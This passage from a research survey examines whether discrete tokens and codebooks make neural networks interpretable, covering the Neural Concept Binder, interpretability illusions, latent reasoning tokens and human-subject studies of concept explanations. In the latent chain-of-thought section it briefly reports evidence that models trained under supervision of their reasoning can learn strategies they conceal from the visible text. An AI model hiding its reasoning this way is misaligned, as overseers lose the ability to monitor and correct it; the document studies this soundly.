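A cube code that scored 0.24 would therefore be missing from the list, even though the classifier used it. Evidence against a class, such as a sphere code that makes the first class less likely, would be missing too. Because the method adds up contributions over many pictures, the five codes for a class may never all have been important in the same picture. *Neural Concept Binder* joins them with "and", but the scores don't show whether the classifier needs all five or whether any two would be enough.

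The ambiguous codes add to the difficulty. A large red cube may share both the "large" code and the "red or gray" code with the first class, and the summary doesn't show whether that is enough. In the third class, the researchers apparently took "small or blue" to mean blue, which makes sense because they knew every object in the class was large, but someone with only the codes couldn't have made that choice.

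#### When gray is misleading

In a second experiment, every large cube in the first class was gray in the training pictures, though the rule for that class didn't require it. In the test pictures, these cubes could be any colour. The classifier was right on 99.22 percent of pictures with the original pattern and 79.29 percent of the test pictures.

A reader of the summary "a large gray object" would have expected this kind of failure, but the size of the drop suggests that the summary is too strict. If the three classes are equally common and accuracy on the other two stayed at about 99 percent, the classifier still recognised about 39 percent of the large cubes. If it had required gray, and all eight colours were equally common, it would have recognised only one in eight. So it probably accepted some large cubes of other colours, but the summary doesn't help predict which ones. For example,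 it doesn't help predict how the classifier would treat a large blue cube, which has the size of the first class and the colour of the third.

The researchers tried two remedies. They penalised the classifier during training whenever its importance scores highlighted the gray codes. Separately, they set the gray codes to zero in every picture and retrained the classifier. Both remedies made it more accurate on the test pictures, and zeroing the codes worked better.

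Deleting the gray codes worked, which is good evidence that they carried much of the misleading information and that people had found most of the relevant ones. It is weaker evidence about the original classifier, because retraining produced a new one. Deletion also leaves a gray cube with fewer colour codes than a red cube, so a classifier could learn to recognise gray by the missing codes. A more direct test would keep the original classifier, replace all the gray codes of a large cube with those of a red cube, and count how often the classifier's answer changes.

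### Descriptions that fail on new data

A description can match a network closely on familiar data but fail on new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows this with small transformers that predict closing brackets in strings such as "([]{})". The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

To choose the right closing bracket, the network's second attention layer finds the last bracket that is still open by comparing vectors for different positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues grouped these vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster, which is essentially vector quantization applied after training. They also tried keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most.

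On strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified networks nearly always made the same predictions as the original, even with only four dimensions. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified versions often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needed for unfamiliar strings.

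A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In a third version, the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied this version would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

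The problem also appeared in models that complete code. These models were trained on Java programs, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the models had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. However, there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java programs. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the clusters to more varied data might reduce the problem in some cases.

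These results are most relevant to codes that someone adds after training to summarize a network's state, like those in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. When the codes are built into the network, there is no separate simplified model that could diverge from the real one. But people still choose the names and run the swaps on familiar examples, so the conclusions may not hold for unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues guard against this by testing on cities or sentence templates that were not used to find the feature. For image tokens, one could repeat the swaps with new combinations of properties and new lighting.

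### Reasoning in discrete tokens

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text to try to follow how the model reached its answer. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers increasingly question whether such text reflects the computation behind the answer. Some newer models reason in internal vectors instead, which is faster but leaves nothing to read.

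In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make this hidden reasoning readable with discrete tokens. They call their method the first of its kind, but *Thinking Without Words* (April 2026) had already proposed reasoning in tokens from a reserved codebook.

Chang and colleagues build their codebook by turning written solutions to maths problems into images, compressing the images with a network designed to read documents, and replacing the resulting vectors with tokens from a list of 10,000. A language model then learns to produce these tokens before its answer. On four sets of school-level problems, one model with four billion parameters used 5.4 reasoning tokens on average and solved 63.2 percent of the problems. It solved 79.3 percent with written reasoning, which took 108.4 tokens on average, and 47.8 percent with no reasoning before the answer.

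A separate decoder translates the tokens into text. Both networks learn from worked solutions, but a stop-gradient prevents the decoder's errors from changing the language model, so the translation doesn't interfere with the reasoning. The language model never receives the translated text. As with redrawn pictures, the text shows how the decoder interprets the tokens, but it is the language model that uses them to produce the answer.

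The final stage of training creates an indirect link between the tokens' translation and how the model uses them. Another language model tries to solve the problem using the translated text, and the first model is rewarded if that answer is correct. This favours tokens that translate into helpful text, but it doesn't require the first model to use the steps in that text, because the reward depends only on the other model's answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also cites evidence that models trained under supervision of their reasoning can learn to use strategies that they conceal from the text.

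#### Does the text match the computation?

The published translations are often close to a sensible solution. In one problem, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The translation multiplies 3 by 60 to get 180, then multiplies 180 by 3 to get 540, which is the model's answer. The translation gives the distances in miles, but the arithmetic is right.

Another translation doesn't lead to the answer. In the problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it will take before the tree starts earning money. The translated text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12 and stops. The model still correctly answers 1.

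Chang and colleagues attribute the wrong numbers to noise in the translation and conclude that the tokens reliably carry the mathematical logic. They may be right, but the translated text also never subtracts the yearly cost or compares the earnings with the cost of planting. The model may instead have got its answer mostly from the question, since two million lemons would obviously pay for a $90 tree within a year. The model that answered without any reasoning got nearly half the problems right, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the tokens contained the solution.

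The best evidence that the tokens matter comes from a test that limited their number. When Chang and colleagues forced the model to answer after at most four tokens, its average score fell by 12.4 points, compared with only 2.7 points when the limit was ten. The model evidently needs the later tokens for some problems, but the test doesn't show that it needs them for the steps in the translation. Part of the drop may also have come from interrupting the model at a point where it had not learned to answer.

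An interchange intervention could settle the matter more directly. It would take the tokens that the model produces when James's sprints are 70 metres long and insert them into the original problem, where the sprints are 60 metres. The model should then answer 630 if it uses the calculation that the text describes, but still answer 540 if it works mainly from the question. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), by some of the same researchers, had already tested whether changing a model's reasoning vectors predictably controls its output, but those vectors were continuous. Chang and colleagues report no such swap for their discrete tokens.

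## What people can predict and correct by reading tokens

A network is interpretable to a person if that person can use what they see to predict the network's output, spot a wrong output, or correct the network so that it stops making the mistake. Marconato and colleagues similarly define the goal as a representation that lets a machine communicate with a specific person.

People can misread tokens even when the tokens are aligned. A CLEVR scene with ten objects has forty tokens to check, and a reader may overlook the one that marks the seventh object as rubber, even if every token is perfectly aligned and correctly named. Marconato and colleagues mention inattention, confusion and information overload as reasons people may misread aligned concepts, and they consider presentation about as important as content. For slot-based systems, a plain table of tokens would be a poor presentation, because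 the reader also needs to see which part of the picture each row describes.

Codes don't have to align perfectly with human concepts for people to predict a classifier's answers. If the classifier uses only shape and size, people can predict its answers even if one of the colour codes means "red or gray". How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the task.

People can also predict a network's output without understanding it. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time, someone who ignores the tokens and gives the correct answer will predict its output 95 percent of the time. A good test therefore needs many cases where the network is wrong, as in Garg and colleagues' study of film reviews.

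### Four questions about a token

The Neural Concept Binder comes with tools for inspecting its tokens. According to *Neural Concept Binder*, a user can ask four kinds of question:

- **What are examples of this token?** The system shows stored examples, or finds other pictures that receive the same token.
- **Why this token and not that one?** The system shows examples of both, and the user looks for the difference.
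- **What if the object had a different token?** The system replaces the object's block with a stored one from the other cluster, and the decoder redraws the object.
- **Which tokens are similar to this one?** The system compares the distances between the stored vectors.

The answer to the second question explains less than the question's wording suggests. Someone who asks why an object received H5 and not H1 gets more pictures of H5 and H1 objects. The object received H5 because its block was closer to a stored H5 vector, and the pictures may not show which feature of the object made it closer. None of the four questions is about the program that uses the tokens.

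After inspecting the tokens, the user can revise them. Merging two tokens gives both clusters the same number, so a program that receives only numbers can no longer distinguish the two purples. Deleting a token removes its stored vectors, and objects that would have received it usually get the nearest remaining token. The user can also add a token by supplying examples of it.

### Correcting tokens in a visual Sudoku

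The main test of these revisions is a Sudoku puzzle with pictures in place of digits. Each digit corresponds to a combination of properties, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The grid starts with 51 pictures and 30 empty cells, and the puzzle comes with up to ten example pictures for each digit. The Neural Concept Binder turns all the pictures into tokens. A decision tree learns from the examples which tokens go with which digit, then assigns a digit to each of the 51 pictures in the grid. An ordinary Sudoku program then tries to fill in the empty cells.

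These are the results on full CLEVR with ten examples per digit. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between runs.

| Source of the tokens or labels | Digits misread | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Binder, original | 4.5% | 38% ± 27 |
| Same, revised by GPT-4 | 7.2% | 28% ± 20 |
| Same, revised by a simulated "human" | 3.9% | 49% ± 37 |
| Network trained on property labels | 1.3% | 78% ± 0.4 |
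| True property labels | 0% | 100% |

Even a small error rate leaves most puzzles unsolved, because one misclassified picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. If each picture has a 95.5 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 51 are right is 0.955⁵¹, or about 10 percent. The actual figure was 38 percent, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the puzzles, partly because some runs were much worse than others. Errors probably also cluster within a puzzle, since a decision tree that has a faulty rule for the digit 4 may misclassify several 4s. Puzzles that start with fewer pictures have fewer chances for error. With five examples per digit, the solver completed 21 percent of puzzles that started with 71 pictures and 35 percent of those that started with 31.

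The improvement from 38 to 49 percent is hard to interpret because there were only three runs. *Neural Concept Binder* also reports that, excluding models with poor continuous blocks, the revised tokens average 73 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. These figures imply that the three runs solved about 2, 53 and 92 percent of the puzzles after revision. So revision did not fix the worst run, which makes sense because deleting tokens can't separate properties that the continuous blocks have mixed together.

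The "human" reviser was a decision tree trained to predict the objects' true properties from their tokens, and the researchers deleted the tokens that contributed little to its predictions. The paper describes this feedback as simulated but then calls the results "human revisions". The test therefore shows that the tokens can be corrected, but it doesn't show whether people can do it.

People might do better or worse than the tree. The tree had the true labels for its training objects, while a person would have to look through examples of what could be several hundred tokens and might get bored. But the tree never merged duplicate tokens, such as the two purples, and duplicates are probably the easiest fault for a person to notice. GPT-4 looked at example pictures, as a person would. Its revisions raised the share of solved puzzles from 12 to 16 percent with three examples per digit, but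 made the results worse with ten.

### Can people learn what a representation means?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment with real participants. Participants saw a target picture and a second picture, which they adjusted until it was close enough to the target. They did this with a set of controls, one for each part of the network's representation. They could skip a question after 30 seconds of active effort (45 in a later experiment). People who understand the controls should be able to match the target quickly, because they know which control to move and in which direction.

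The researchers used dSprites, the set of simple white shapes, and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each set, fifteen people recruited online tried three models. The first was an ordinary autoencoder, in which each control changed several things at once. The second was a variational autoencoder, which tends to separate the factors better. The third had one control for each true factor.

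| Targets matched | Ordinary autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One control per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines | 34% | 63% | 83% |

This is good evidence that disentanglement helps people, and the order matches the models' disentanglement scores. But even with perfect disentanglement, participants failed to match a quarter of the dSprites targets. Some of these failures may be due to the time limit or to the strict threshold, which required 90 percent agreement between the pictures.

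Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which participants looked at example pictures and judged whether one part of the representation had a low, medium or high value. In one version with Sinelines, they were right 81 percent of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and only 65 percent for the model with one control per factor. People who thought aloud said that they had just matched pictures by eye. The first of the Neural Concept Binder's four questions may have the same problem, because someone can sort new pictures correctly by comparing them with examples without knowing what a token means.

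#### A discrete control

Another experiment used handwritten digits, with 15 people for each model. The best model had one discrete control for the digit, learned from labels, and four or more continuous controls for style. Participants using it matched 73 percent of the targets, compared with 38 percent for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. In a separate think-aloud study, people called the discrete control "number", "digit" or "class", and agreed much less about some of the continuous ones.

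InfoGAN is a better comparison for tokens learned without labels. This image generator had learned a discrete control for the digit without them, though imperfectly. Participants using InfoGAN matched only 51 percent of the targets. The models differed in other ways too, so labels may not explain the whole gap.

Several participants in the experiment never touched the discrete control, apparently because the practice questions included only sliders. This was part of the reason the researchers excluded people who solved none of the seven questions.

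Interactive reconstruction tests whether people understand how a decoder turns a representation into a picture. To predict which tokens a network will assign, they also need to understand its encoder. *DisParQ* (2026) came closer to testing this, with 120 participants. They saw pictures of a part that a vision model had learned to recognise, such as part of an animal, and a new picture with four marked regions. They chose the region where the model would find the part, or "none of the above". The same task would also work for tokens. Guessing would give a score of at most 25 percent, so a score well above that would show that people can predict where a learned concept will appear.

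Other studies test only whether people recognise a concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people chose a picture that fitted a learned concept, picked the odd one out among five and named concepts in one or two words. Success at these tasks would help with naming tokens, but it wouldn't show that people could predict the model's answers.

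### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well people cope with longer lists of concepts. They recruited 125 people online and gave each person ten pictures. Three groups also got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The interface used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, such as a bedroom. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

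| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the picture that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last row shows how often the highest-scoring scene was the model's answer. The computer did the arithmetic, and the researchers had chosen pictures for which the true concepts always led to the right scene. All the errors therefore came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Anyone who also had to weigh 32 concepts in their head would probably do worse.

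The 4.8-point advantage of eight concepts over example pictures may be due to chance. Individual scores had standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, and if the four groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points.

When participants chose between explanations of different lengths and could see how well each length matched the model, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. A ten-object CLEVR scene exceeds this with forty tokens, and could have 160 with the Neural Concept Binder's sixteen blocks. The comparison isn't exact, because the network supplies the tokens, and a reader has to look for them in the picture only to check whether they are right.

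Designers can shorten an explanation, sometimes with only a small loss of accuracy. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on a codebook of image parts. When they limited each bird species to its ten most important codes, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 67.2 percent, but further training raised it to 86.1 percent. They describe the codebook as a human-interpretable vocabulary that users can edit without retraining. They support this with automatic measures, such as how consistently a code appears on the same part of a bird. The best result on that measure with a frozen image network was only 0.47 out of 1. The classifier also uses a continuous score for each code, which a list of codes would leave out.

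### Can people spot and correct errors?

Concept bottleneck models offer the best evidence on correction, because people have tried to use them for real decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they distinguished two species of sparrow. The models used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly, and got no feedback.

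There were four conditions, and the results for emails were as follows:

| Help from the model | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Its answer | 81% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% |

People did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three didn't differ significantly from one another. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer. This difference only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that concepts helped people spot the model's errors, as readable tokens are meant to do.

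From two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts, and especially the ability to change them, can improve people's decisions more than the model's answer alone, if the task is difficult for people, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actually interact with the model. The sparrow task was meant to have clearer concepts and less familiar objects than the email task. People mainly changed concepts that the model had detected wrongly. However, they chose whether to interact, so those who did may have been more careful.

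Many people don't change a model's concepts even when they can. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. All of them could change the model's concepts, but only 7 did. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack, and 23 of the 52 who could change the concepts did so. Only 14 of the 93 changes in the first study and 29 of the 243 in the second altered the model's answer.

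The concepts made people agree with the model more often but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, though the skin study, with 12 experts, could have detected only a large improvement. Furby and colleagues also found that changing concepts often increased trust in the model, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Tokens could also lead people to agree with a model without becoming more accurate, since a description like "red, cube, metal" may look trustworthy even when it is wrong.

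Results with *prototypes*, typical examples that a model compares with new inputs, are also mixed. In *EPIC* (2025), people who saw prototype explanations were confident about an image classifier's correct answers but struggled to identify its wrong ones. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two groups of 25 people on a program that drives a simulated racing car. The group that saw prototypes was better at anticipating the program's failures, though not more confident overall.

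In an earlier experiment that Furby and colleagues describe, people usefully corrected a model by deleting concepts. This is the closest human counterpart to the Sudoku revisions. The model, which was similar to a concept bottleneck, was trained on pictures in which certain concepts often occurred together. After that pattern changed, participants chose which concepts to remove. Removing these worked better than removing random ones and only slightly less well than retraining the model.

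### The missing experiment

None of these studies used discrete tokens for the properties of objects, and nobody appears to have tested such tokens with people. A suitable experiment could use a classifier that receives only the Neural Concept Binder's tokens and has a known fault, such as relying on gray to recognise large cubes.

Participants would first have a fixed time to explore the tokens with the four questions. Then they would do three tasks:

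1. Predict the classifier's answers for new objects from their tokens. The classifier should be wrong about half of these objects, and some should have new combinations of properties, such as a large blue cube.
2. Predict how the answer would change if one token were replaced, with the replacement taken from a real object.
3. Merge or delete tokens to correct the fault. The researchers would then test the classifier on new pictures and compare the result with the decision tree's revisions and with the same number of random ones.

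Comparison groups would show where any success came from. One group would get the true property labels in the same format, to show how well people could do with perfect tokens. Another would get shuffled tokens, and a third would see only pictures with the classifier's past answers. A fourth could adjust the continuous blocks with sliders, as in Ross and colleagues' experiment, to test whether making the codes discrete helps people. Some participants should work with single objects and others with whole scenes, to find out how many tokens are too many.

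The experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference, if individual scores vary as much as in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, where the standard deviation was about 25 points. It should also use several separately trained models. The three models in the Sudoku test solved between 2 and 92 percent of the puzzles after revision, so a study of only one could have made the tokens look useless or excellent.
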